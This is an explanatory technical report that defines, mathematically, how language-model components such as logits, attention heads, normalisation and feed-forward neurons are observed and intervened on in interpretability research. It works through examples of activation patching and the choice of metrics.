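# How autoregressive language models and their attention heads are defined mathematically for interventions in interpretability research

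## The next-token distribution and the idea of an intervention

An autoregressive language model takes a piece of text and gives, for every item in a fixed list, the probability that it comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models, nearly all of which use the transformer, a neural-network design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer multiplies its input by large arrays of learned numbers, layer after layer, to produce the probabilities. Training sets these numbers automatically, so the engineers who build a model can read every number in it without knowing what most of them do.

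Interpretability research tries to explain how a model's internal parts affect its output probabilities. A researcher proposes an explanation of one part, for example that it copies a name from earlier in the sentence. To test the explanation, the researcher changes that part while the model runs and measures how the output probabilities change. The result means little unless other people know exactly what the researcher changed and measured, which requires mathematical definitions.

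### Tokens and the chain rule

A token is a chunk of text, such as a common word, a fragment like "ing", or a single character. The vocabulary $V$ is the finite set of tokens a model can handle, and a sequence $x_1, \dots, x_T$ is $T$ tokens in order. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) compares ways of splitting the sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie." Single characters give a sequence of length 36. Whole words give 7, but a word vocabulary has to be very large and still has no entry for a new word. Practical systems therefore use word fragments. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) shows, for a selection of model families, that vocabularies have grown far beyond the 32,000 or so entries of older designs.

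The chain rule of probability splits the probability of a whole text into one factor per token:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

This identity holds without any assumptions about language. Each factor comes from a next-token distribution, which gives the probability of every vocabulary item given the tokens so far. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.05 at the start of a text, "Colosseum" 0.001 after "The", and "is" 0.2 after "The Colosseum". The three-token text then has probability 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.2, or one in 100,000. The first factor has no earlier token to depend on, so Phuong and Hutter put a special beginning-of-sequence token in front of every text. Generating text adds a random draw from each distribution, which happens outside the network.

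### Logits and the softmax

The network's last layer leaves a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers at each position. The unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary item, turns that vector into one score per item, $z = W_U x$. These scores are the logits. The softmax function then converts them into probabilities:

$$p_v=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u\in V}e^{z_u}}$$

Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit changes nothing, because the factor $e^c$ appears above and below the line and cancels:

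$$\frac{e^{z_v+c}}{\sum_u e^{z_u+c}}=\frac{e^c\,e^{z_v}}{e^c\sum_u e^{z_u}}=p_v$$

Conversely, if two sets of logits produce the same distribution, they differ by the same constant for every token. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) contains a proof. For any two tokens $a$ and $b$, the ratio $p_a/p_b$ equals $e^{z_a-z_b}$, so the distribution fixes every difference between logits. So we cannot tell from a logit of 7 alone whether a token is likely. The distribution depends only on the differences between logits, which are also differences of log-probabilities: $z_a-z_b=\log p_a-\log p_b$.

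Kadav and colleagues use this freedom by subtracting the same vector from every row of $W_U$ before compressing it. This shifts all logits equally and leaves the uncompressed model's predictions unchanged. Two copies of a model can therefore assign different logits to "Paris" and still give the same next-token distribution for every input.

Models that apply a nonlinear function to the logits before the softmax are an exception. Google's Gemma 4 passes each logit through a soft cap, $s\tanh(z/s)$, which keeps it between $-s$ and $s$. With $s=30$, raw logits of 1 and 3 are 1.99 apart after capping, while raw logits of 31 and 33 are only 0.76 apart. Only the capped logits have the shift property, so anyone reporting a logit difference for such a model has to specify whether it was measured before or after capping.

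### Four measures of the same change

An intervention changes the whole next-token distribution, and researchers usually want to summarize the change in one number. For example, a model with a three-token vocabulary might assign logits of 1 to "Paris", 3 to "Rome" and 2 to "the" after the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Intervention A adds 2 to the logit of "Paris", intervention B adds 2 to the logits of both "Paris" and "Rome", and intervention C subtracts 2 from the logit of "Rome".

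| Run | Logits (Paris, Rome, the) | Probabilities | Logit difference, Paris − Rome | Log-probability of Paris | KL divergence from unchanged run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1, 3, 2 | 0.090, 0.665, 0.245 | −2 | −2.41 | 0 |
| A | 3, 3, 2 | 0.422, 0.422, 0.155 | 0 | −0.86 | 0.27 |
| B | 3, 5, 2 | 0.114, 0.844, 0.042 | −2 | −2.17 | 0.25 |
| C | 1, 1, 2 | 0.212, 0.212, 0.576 | 0 | −1.55 | 0.47 |

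The last column is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_v p_v\log(p_v/q_v)$, where $p$ is the unchanged distribution and $q$ is the distribution after the intervention. It is zero only when the two are identical, and it reflects both intended and unintended changes in probability. Logarithms are natural.

Intervention B represents a component that favours city names in general. B leaves the logit difference unchanged, so this metric suits a researcher studying how the model picks *which* city. B slightly raises both the probability and log-probability of "Paris", and its KL divergence is almost as large as A's.

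Intervention C shows a weakness of the logit difference. It scores exactly as well as A, although it helped "Paris" only by lowering the logit of a competing token, and the most likely token is now "the". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) warns that if the unchanged run favours the wrong answer, any change that merely damages the model will flatten the distribution and look like an improvement. The paper recommends checking the individual answers as well.

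Researchers still trust the logit difference most because the final vector $x$ is a sum of contributions from all the components and, apart from a normalisation step, the logits are linear in $x$. A component that adds 2 to a logit difference therefore adds 2 whatever the other components contribute, but its effect on probability depends on the starting point. In intervention A, the extra 2 raised the probability of "Paris" from 9% to 42%. Had its logit started at −4, the same 2 would have raised the probability from 0.07% to 0.49%. Log-probability still shows changes in small probabilities clearly, but it barely changes near certainty. If the logit for "Paris" were already 8, another 2 would raise its log-probability by less than 0.01.

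Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that such differences change research conclusions. In one test, they used GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer OpenAI model from 2019, on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier work had identified two attention heads (components that move information between positions) that make the right answer less likely. Zhang and Nanda ran the model on an altered sentence, restored one head's original output at a time, and flagged a head if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. In the altered run, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so no head could lower that average by more than 0.03. The cut-off was −0.027. One of the two harmful heads scored −0.022 and was not flagged, but it was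 flagged when they used the logit difference, which has no lower bound.

A second test concerned where in a prompt the larger GPT-2 XL recalls facts about a subject such as the Eiffel Tower. The effects at the subject's last token were 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. The support for an influential 2022 hypothesis that singled out the last token therefore depends a good deal on the choice of metric.

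To compare prompts, researchers usually rescale the logit difference so that 0 means no effect and 1 means that the intervention carried the output all the way to that of a second, reference run:

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{changed}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{unchanged}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{reference}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{unchanged}}}$$

If the reference run has a logit difference of 3, intervention A scores 2/5, or 0.4. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) still describes this rescaled measure as standard. The value can be above 1 if an intervention pushes the logit difference past the reference, or below 0 if it pushes it in the wrong direction.

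### The causal mask

A transformer keeps one vector per token position, and most of its operations treat each position separately. Only attention lets position $i$ take in information from position $j$. In an autoregressive model, the causal mask allows this only for $j\le i$. The mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before a softmax turns scores into weights, so those positions get a weight of exactly zero.

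The restriction holds for any number of layers. Before the first layer, the vector at position $t$ depends only on token $x_t$. If, after some layer, the vectors at positions 1 to $t$ depend only on tokens 1 to $t$, then so does the next layer's vector at $t$, because it is computed from those vectors alone. Phuong and Hutter can therefore describe the output of a GPT-style model as a matrix whose column $t$ is the distribution of token $t+1$ given tokens 1 to $t$. One pass over $T$ tokens yields $T$ next-token distributions, each the same as a separate run on the shorter text would give. The shift by one is a common source of error, since the output at "in" is the prediction for the token after "in".

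A researcher can use the same reasoning to work out how far a change can spread. Suppose "The Colosseum is in" is four tokens, and the researcher overwrites the vector at "Colosseum" after layer 5. Nothing at "The" can change, while everything at "Colosseum" from that point upward may change. The vectors at "is" and "in" can change only through attention in layer 6 or above. If the researcher instead overwrites the vector at "Colosseum" after the last layer, the prediction after "in" cannot change. In a model without a causal mask, such as BERT, a change at one position can reach all the others.

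### Observing a value and setting it

A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output, and researchers call its intermediate values activations. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) treats the forward pass as a directed acyclic graph, in which computations feed later computations and never loop back. The main path through the graph is the residual stream, the vector at each position to which every attention head and feed-forward layer adds its output. A site is a variable specified by its layer, its position, the component it belongs to, and the stage of that component's computation, all of which are needed to pick out one value.

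A researcher can observe a site by recording its value without changing the run, or intervene on it by replacing the value and recomputing everything that depends on it. One way to observe is the logit lens, which multiplies a residual-stream vector from a middle layer by $W_U$ to see which tokens already have high logits at that layer.

A small network shows why interventions are useful. The input $s$ is 0 or 1, two sites copy it, so $u=s$ and $v=s$, and the output is $y=2u$. Over every possible input, $v$ predicts $y$ perfectly, and we can't distinguish $u$ from $v$ by observing any number of ordinary runs, because the two are always equal. But if we run the network on $s=0$ and set $v$ to 1 by hand, the output stays at 0, whereas setting $u$ to 1 instead changes it to 2.

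Real models raise the same problem. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a probe (a small classifier that reads some property off a model's activations) that signals that a model is reasoning deceptively. Researchers still need a targeted intervention to learn whether the signal is a false alarm. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) similarly distinguishes a picture of attention weights, which mainly shows what a head attended to, from removing the head, which shows what would have happened without it.

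In most sciences such an experiment is only approximate. A doctor, for example, cannot treat a patient and then rerun the same week without the drug. But a trained network is a deterministic function whose weights and operations are all known, so a researcher can stop the computation at any site, replace the value there with any number, and continue. If the input and weights stay the same, any difference in the output comes from that edit, apart from rounding error. Ferrando and colleagues write the edited run with the *do*-operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, as $f(x\mid \mathrm{do}(a=\tilde a))$. This is the output on input $x$ when activation $a$ is set to $\tilde a$, regardless of the value the network would have computed there.

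In activation patching, the most common form of the experiment, $\tilde a$ comes from another run. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for non-experts, breaks it into three passes. In the source run, the researcher saves activations from a prompt such as "The Louvre is in". The base run, on "The Colosseum is in", is left unchanged for comparison. The third pass repeats the base run with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. The experiment does not test for information the prompts share, such as being in English or asking for a place. Patching at "The" has no effect, because the causal mask ensures that the activations there are the same in both runs.

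Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if a later step needs two signals at once, restoring either one alone leaves the output unchanged, although both matter. *PatchLens* therefore goes too far in concluding from an unchanged output that the relevant information was elsewhere, even though the edit itself is exact.

### Indices and conventions

Vectors are columns, so matrices multiply them from the left, as in $Wx$. Layers run from $l=1$ to $L$, heads from $h=1$ to $H$, and positions from 1 to $T$. The residual-stream vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ is $x_i^{l}$, and $x_i^{0}$ is the vector that enters the first layer. In attention, $i$ is the query position, which receives information, and $j$ is the key position, which supplies it. Head $h$ in layer $l$ assigns this pair the weight $A_{ij}^{l,h}$, and each row of $A^{l,h}$ sums to one.

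Published papers follow no common standard for writing vectors and matrices. Ferrando and colleagues use row vectors and write $xW$, a convention that Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in their course notes *Formulation*, call confusing for mathematicians. Transposing every matrix and reversing the order of every product converts between row and column notation. Papers that use column vectors can still differ in how they arrange the attention matrix. Barez and colleagues give each query a row, so the rows sum to one, while Phuong and Hutter give each query a column, so the columns sum to one.

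Papers also differ in how they number heads. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, number the heads of a layer from 0 to $H$, which, read literally, gives one head too many. Experimental papers mostly name heads by layer and head number, both counted from zero. For example, the harmful head that the probability measure missed in Zhang and Nanda's test is 11.10, the eleventh head of the twelfth and last layer of GPT-2 small. This report keeps these zero-based names to match the original papers.

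## Heads and neurons as first defined, 2017 to 2020

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation model with two stacks of six layers. The encoder processes the source sentence, and the decoder produces the translation one token at a time. Each decoder layer has three sub-layers: masked attention over the translation so far, attention over the encoder's output, and a feed-forward layer that processes each position separately. GPT-style language models have no encoder, so their layers contain only the masked attention and the feed-forward layer.

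Five years later, Phuong and Hutter found no published pseudocode for any version of this architecture. Their pseudocode for a GPT model, including training and text generation, takes fewer than 50 lines, compared with about 2,000 for a self-contained C program. It specifies every bias vector and exactly where each normalisation step occurs, details that matter to someone who wants to change one value and leave the rest alone.

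### One attention head, step by step

The equations below describe one head in one layer and omit the indices $l$ and $h$. The vector $x_i$ is the attention sub-layer's input at position $i$.

$$q_i=W_Qx_i,\qquad k_j=W_Kx_j,\qquad v_j=W_Vx_j$$

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\ \text{ if } j\le i,\qquad s_{ij}=-\infty\ \text{ if } j>i$$

$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m}e^{s_{im}}},\qquad r_i=\sum_{j}A_{ij}v_j$$

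The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ turn each vector into a shorter query, key and value. The attention score $s_{ij}$ is the scaled dot product of query $i$ and key $j$, with the causal mask applied to later positions. The softmax turns each row of scores into a row of the attention pattern $A$. The result vector $r_i$ is the average of the value vectors, weighted by row $i$ of $A$.

Vaswani and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a query, so that scores do not grow with the size of the head. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ brings the variance back to 1. With $d_k=64$, a typical unscaled dot product is about 8 in size, and a gap of 8 between two scores makes one weight almost 3,000 times the other. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the softmax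 then has gradients too small for training.

As with logits, only the differences between the scores in a row matter. For example, the bias $b_K$ that Phuong and Hutter include in every key adds the same amount to every score in row $i$, so no edit to $b_K$ can change the pattern.

Papers use "attention score" or "score" for different quantities. Phuong and Hutter use "score" for the dot product before scaling, while *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, uses "attention score" for the weights after the softmax. In a head with $d_k=64$, adding 1 to the scaled score multiplies that position's weight, relative to the others, by 2.72, while adding 1 to the unscaled dot product multiplies it by 1.13. Adding 1 to the weight makes the row sum to 2 instead of 1.

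The 2017 base model has $d=512$ numbers per position, 8 heads and a feed-forward layer with 2,048 hidden units. The table gives its shapes in column notation, next to those of a toy head small enough to compute by hand.

| Object | Shape | 2017 base model | Toy head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual vector $x_i$ | $d$ | 512 | 3 |
| Query $q_i$, key $k_j$ | $d_k$ | 64 | 1 |
| Value $v_j$, result vector $r_i$ | $d_v$ | 64 | 1 |
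| $W_Q$, $W_K$ | $d_k\times d$ | 64 × 512 | 1 × 3 |
| $W_V$ | $d_v\times d$ | 64 × 512 | 1 × 3 |
| Pattern $A$ | $T\times T$ | depends on the text | 3 × 3 |
| Output matrix $W_O$, all heads together | $d\times Hd_v$ | 512 × 512 | 3 × 1 |
| Feed-forward input matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ | $d_{\text{ff}}\times d$ | 2048 × 512 | none |
| Feed-forward output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ | $d\times d_{\text{ff}}$ | 512 × 2048 | none |

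### The toy head

The toy head works on a text with three positions, whose residual vectors are $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$. Each $e_n$ has a 1 in coordinate $n$ and zeros elsewhere. The matrices are

$$W_Q=(0,0,1),\quad W_K=(\ln 2,0,0),\quad W_V=(4,0,2),\quad W_O=(1,0,0)^\top$$

The model has no normalisation and no feed-forward layer, and $\sqrt{d_k}=1$. Its two possible answers are A and B. The logit of A is the first coordinate of the final residual vector, and the logit of B is always 0.

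At position 3 the query is $W_Qe_3=1$, so each score equals the key.

| Key position $j$ | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key $k_j$, and score $s_{3j}$ | $\ln 2$ | 0 | 0 |
| $e^{s_{3j}}$ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight $A_{3j}$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Value $v_j$ | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Weight × value | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The result is $2+0+0.5=2.5$. Multiplying by $W_O$ gives the head output $(2.5,0,0)^\top$, and adding $e_3$ gives a final residual vector of $(2.5,0,1)^\top$. The logit difference between A and B is therefore 2.5, which gives A a probability of 92%.

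At positions 1 and 2 the query is 0, so all visible positions get equal weight:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&0.5&0\\0.5&0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The results at the three positions are 4, 2 and 2.5. At position 1 the logit difference is 5, one more than the result, because $e_1$ already has a 1 in the coordinate that A reads. At position 3 the whole difference comes from the head.

Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, trained a model of similar size instead of choosing its numbers by hand. It has one layer, one head and two-dimensional vectors, and it learned to output the most recent even number after every plus sign. Its head has no output matrix, because the result vector and the residual vector both have two entries and can be added directly. The result vector is therefore also the head output, whereas in the toy head the result vector is a single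 number and the head output has three entries.

### Changing one head in a concatenated layer

A standard layer runs its heads in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues join the result vectors end to end and multiply the long vector by one output matrix:

$$\text{Attention}_i=W_O\begin{pmatrix}r_i^1\\ \vdots\\ r_i^H\end{pmatrix}$$

In the base model, eight results of 64 numbers form a vector of 512. This formula is convenient for computing the layer, but it contains no variable for what one head adds to the residual stream. Suppose the toy head had a neighbour whose result at position 3 is 1, and the output matrix were

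$$W_O=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The joined vector is $(2.5,1)^\top$ and the layer adds $(1.5,0,0)^\top$. A researcher who records only the layer's output sees 1.5 and cannot tell whether it came from 2.5 and −1 or from 1 and 0.5. Setting that output to zero removes both heads. To remove only the toy head, the researcher has to zero the first entry of the joined vector before the multiplication. The layer then adds −1.

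The joined vector keeps the heads' results separate, but it doesn't show how much each head affects the layer's output. If the neighbour's column of $W_O$ were $(-10,0,0)^\top$, its result of 1 would change the output more than the toy head's 2.5. Splitting $W_O$ into one block of columns per head gives each head's contribution, and work from 2021 built on that step. Phuong and Hutter also include an output bias $b_O$, which belongs to no head, so the layer still adds $b_O$ when every head is set to zero.

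The term "head output" is ambiguous for the same reason. In the 2017 equations, $\text{head}_i$ is the vector before multiplication by the output matrix, with 64 numbers per position. Zhang and colleagues use "head output" for the vector after multiplication, which has as many numbers as the residual stream. Copying the entire vector from another run has the same effect at either stage, because the output matrix maps equal inputs to equal outputs. The effect of changing a single coordinate depends on the stage, because changing one coordinate before the multiplication usually changes every coordinate after it.

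### Talking-heads attention

In the standard design, the heads of a layer have no effect on one another until the layer adds up their outputs. Shazeer, Lan and colleagues (2020), in *Talking-Heads Attention*, changed this by adding two small learned matrices to each attention layer. A matrix $M$ mixes the scores of different heads before the softmax, and a matrix $N$ mixes their weights after it:

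$$\tilde s_{ij}^{\,b}=\sum_a M_{ab}\,s_{ij}^{\,a},\qquad \tilde A_{ij}^{\,c}=\sum_b N_{bc}\,A_{ij}^{\,b},\qquad r_i^{\,c}=\sum_j\tilde A_{ij}^{\,c}\,v_j^{\,c}$$

Here $A^b$ is the softmax of the mixed scores $\tilde s^{\,b}$. The index $a$ labels sets of queries and keys, $b$ labels softmax patterns, and $c$ labels sets of values. The number of each can differ, so a layer might have 6 sets of queries and keys, 24 patterns and 6 sets of values.

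This mixing complicates interventions on the toy head. Suppose that at position 3 the toy head's softmax pattern is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), another pattern is (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), and $N$ applies half of each to the toy head's values. The mixed weights are (0.375, 0.25, 0.375) and the result is 2.25. Zeroing the other pattern lowers the result to 1.25, although the toy head's own pattern and values are unchanged. Zeroing only the toy head's pattern still leaves a result of 1. "Removing the head" could therefore mean removing its queries and keys, its pattern or its values, which are different experiments. The entries of $N$ can also be negative or large, so the mixed weights need not sum to one.

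A trained model could learn matrices close to the identity, which would leave the heads nearly separate. In a 12-layer BERT model with 12 heads per layer, Shazeer and colleagues found that the diagonal entries of the learned matrices were not noticeably larger than the rest. They concluded that no pair of query and key corresponds to any particular value vector.

Mixing also improved the models. With the number of parameters held nearly constant, raising the number of heads from 24 to 48 made an ordinary T5 model (a Google text-to-text transformer) worse, increasing its log-perplexity, the average negative log-probability of the correct token, from 1.669 to 1.682. With talking heads, the same change lowered log-perplexity from 1.624 to 1.603. But mixing slowed training, and each step with 48 heads took 0.32 seconds instead of 0.21. The standard separation of heads is therefore a design choice,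 and the better-scoring design in this comparison lacks it. Interpretability research has nevertheless kept the standard form as its default, and the 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues still describes a layer as a set of independent heads.

### Normalisation before or after

Layer normalisation rescales a vector so that its entries have mean 0 and variance 1, then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$ to each entry:

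$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\frac{x-m}{\sqrt{v}}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

Here $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the entries of $x$, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The 2017 model normalises after each addition. GPT-2 normalises the input to each sub-layer, and once more before the unembedding:

$$\text{2017:}\quad x\leftarrow \mathrm{LN}(x+\mathrm{Sub}(x))\qquad\qquad \text{GPT-2:}\quad x\leftarrow x+\mathrm{Sub}(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

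In the GPT-2 order, a head's output stays unchanged in the residual stream, and later components add their outputs to the stream. In the 2017 order, every sub-layer rescales everything that earlier ones contributed, so the final vector is no longer a plain sum. Ferrando and colleagues report that modern models consistently normalise before each block. Many, including Llama 2, use RMSNorm, a simpler version that does not subtract the mean.

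Even one normalisation at the end changes how an edit affects the logits. If the toy model normalised its final vector $(2.5,0,1)^\top$, with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, the logit difference would be 1.30 instead of 2.5. Doubling the head's output to 5 would raise it only to 1.39, because the larger entry also increases the variance. Researchers can merge $\gamma$ and $\beta$ into the next matrix, but not the division by $\sqrt v$, because it depends on the input.

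Normalising before each sub-layer also creates two sites for intervention where the 2017 design has one. Changing the residual vector before attention in layer 5 affects that attention sub-layer and everything after it, since the stream carries the change forward. Changing only the normalised copy affects the attention sub-layer and whatever depends on its output, but does not directly change the stream. Papers also number the residual vectors differently, with Ferrando and colleagues using $x^l$ for the vector that leaves layer $l$ and Zhang and colleagues using it for the vector that enters.

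### The feed-forward layer and its neurons

The feed-forward sub-layer applies the same function at every position:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=W_{\text{out}}\,f(W_{\text{in}}x+b_{\text{in}})+b_{\text{out}}$$

The nonlinearity $f$ acts on each entry separately. Vaswani and colleagues used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that gives slightly negative outputs for negative inputs.

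Each of the $d_{\text{ff}}$ hidden units is a neuron. If $w_n$ is row $n$ of $W_{\text{in}}$, the neuron's pre-activation is $w_n^\top x+b_n$, and its activation is the value after the nonlinearity, $a_n=f(w_n^\top x+b_n)$. The two are different intervention sites. With ReLU, changing a pre-activation from −3 to −1 has no effect, because both give an activation of 0. Setting the activation to −1 changes the output, although no input could give that neuron a negative activation.

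### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Writing the matrix product as a sum shows what each neuron contributes:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_{n=1}^{d_{\text{ff}}}a_n\,u_n+b_{\text{out}}$$

The vector $u_n$ is column $n$ of $W_{\text{out}}$. Changing neuron $n$'s activation by $\delta$ changes the layer's output by exactly $\delta u_n$, so a researcher knows what the edit adds to the residual stream before running the rest of the model.

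Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, read this sum as a memory lookup. The input weights $w_n$ serve as a key, the output weights $u_n$ as the value stored under it, and the activation measures how strongly the input matches the key. The analogy is older, and *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) traces it to Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the transformer. The layer resembles attention, except that its keys and values are fixed after training instead of being computed from the text, and no softmax makes the activations sum to one.

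To find out what the keys match, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons per layer, and sampled 10 neurons from each layer. For each neuron they collected the 25 text prefixes from the training data that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that appeared in at least three of the prefixes. They found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, and 3.6 per neuron on average. One neuron in the first layer responded to prefixes ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to descriptions of television shows. Neurons in lower layers generally matched surface wording, while those in upper layers matched topics.

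The evidence about values is weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each $u_n$ by the unembedding matrix to find the token it promotes most, and compared it with the token that followed the neuron's strongest trigger. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10, and agreement rose to 3.5% in the upper layers. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but even there, most values do not predict the next token in this simple sense. Each layer's output also combines many neurons. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every neuron in it.

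The students saw only the strongest triggers, which may make neurons look more consistent than they are. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested this on Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, by measuring how distinguishable the texts that activate a unit are. At their highest activations, neurons scored about as well as features from transcoders, which are separately trained sparse approximations of feed-forward layers. When the texts came from the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the transcoder features' scores. A description based on the strongest examples may therefore fail to predict what happens when a researcher changes a neuron at an ordinary activation level.

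### Gated neurons

In most current models a neuron has two input branches. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the single input matrix with two, and multiplied their outputs entry by entry. The best-known version is SwiGLU:

$$a=\mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}x),\qquad \mathrm{FFN}(x)=W_{\text{out}}\,a,\qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Papers also call $\mathrm{Swish}$ SiLU and refer to $W_{\text{out}}$ as the down-projection. Because the layer now has three matrices, Shazeer cut the number of hidden units by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the parameter count the same. In a T5 model, log-perplexity improved from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the success to "divine benevolence". According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), SwiGLU has since become standard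 in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2.

In gated layers, "after the nonlinearity" no longer identifies one number. *Prox* (2026), a paper on speeding up these layers, gives separate names to the up branch, the gate after Swish, and their product. The neuron activation is the product, because it multiplies the output weights. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which edits neurons in a model that processes images and text, likewise defines a neuron as one coordinate of the vector immediately before the down-projection. That model has 18,944 neurons per layer.

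Zeroing either branch or their product sets the neuron's output to zero, but other edits give different results depending on which of the three they change. Suppose the gate after Swish is 1 and the up branch is 3 on one text, and they are 3 and −1 on another. The products are 3 and −3, so replacing the product with its average gives 0. Replacing each branch with its own average gives 2 × 1 = 2.

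The product can also be strongly negative. With a gate input of 2 and an up branch of 3, the activation is 5.28, and the neuron adds 5.28 times its output weights to the stream. With an up branch of −3, the activation is −5.28, and the neuron subtracts the same amount. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, counts a neuron as having fired when its value after the nonlinearity is positive. If this rule is applied to the product, it misses strong negative activations, and if it is applied only to the gate, it doesn't show whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output weights.

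The sign is partly arbitrary as well. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that reversing the signs of both a neuron's up weights and its output weights leaves its behaviour unchanged. Two models can thus compute the same function while one neuron reads 5 in the first and −5 in the second. Shabalin and Piotrowski deal with this by counting each gated neuron as two features, one per sign. At high activations Swish is close to its input, so the product is roughly $gu$, where $g$ is the gate input and $u$ the up branch. The identity

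$$gu=\tfrac14\left[(u+g)^2-(u-g)^2\right]$$

shows why each sign has its own direction. Large positive activations occur when $u+g$ is large, and large negative ones when $u-g$ is strongly negative. The neuron therefore responds to the sum of its two input weight vectors in one case and to their difference in the other.

### Which numbers count as neurons

Some papers use "neuron" more broadly. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) defines a neuron as a single output dimension of any component. By that definition, a layer output in BERT base has 768 neurons and a head output has 64. Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word for values after an entry-by-entry nonlinearity and call all other values units or dimensions.

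The narrower usage has a mathematical reason. In a purely linear network $W_2W_1x$, we can rotate the hidden vector with any rotation matrix $R$ and undo the rotation in the next step, since $W_2R^{-1}RW_1x=W_2W_1x$. This changes the hidden coordinates but not the output, so nothing in the architecture makes one set of coordinates more meaningful than another. If a nonlinearity acts on each entry between the two steps, undoing the rotation generally no longer restores the original output. For example, ReLU turns $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$, but if we first rotate $(1,-1)$ by 90 degrees to $(1,1)$, ReLU doesn't change it, and rotating back gives $(1,-1)$. Researchers call coordinates fixed in this way a privileged basis.

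Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how much the choice of coordinates matters. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The parents", where the verb has to agree with the subject, and looked for the smallest set of coordinates that preserves the logit difference between the two verb forms when all other coordinates of the same kind are held at their averages. They needed about 100 times fewer coordinates when they took them just before the down-projection than when they took them from the layer's output just after it. They hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the gap. Earlier comparisons of neurons with learned features had used the output coordinates as the "neurons", which made neurons look much less useful than they are.

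## From reading attention weights to setting them, 2019 to 2020

Attention weights are easy to display, and by 2019 researchers commonly used them to explain predictions. They shaded each word of a text by its weight and took the darkest words as the reason for the model's output. The central question in the dispute that followed was what happens to a prediction when someone replaces the weights.

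### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the practice mainly on a bidirectional LSTM, an older kind of network than the transformer. The LSTM reads a text in both directions and produces one hidden vector per word. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and the average determines the output, for example whether a film review is positive.

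They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the word's input, and the change in output when they deleted the word. They scored agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. In most of the classification tasks, the average agreement between attention and gradients was around 0.4, and in one it was about 0.1. For a simpler network that processes each word separately, it was between 0.65 and 0.81. Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM's hidden vectors cause the difference. Each vector can contain information from the whole text, so a large weight on the vector at "waste" doesn't necessarily mean that the word itself mattered.

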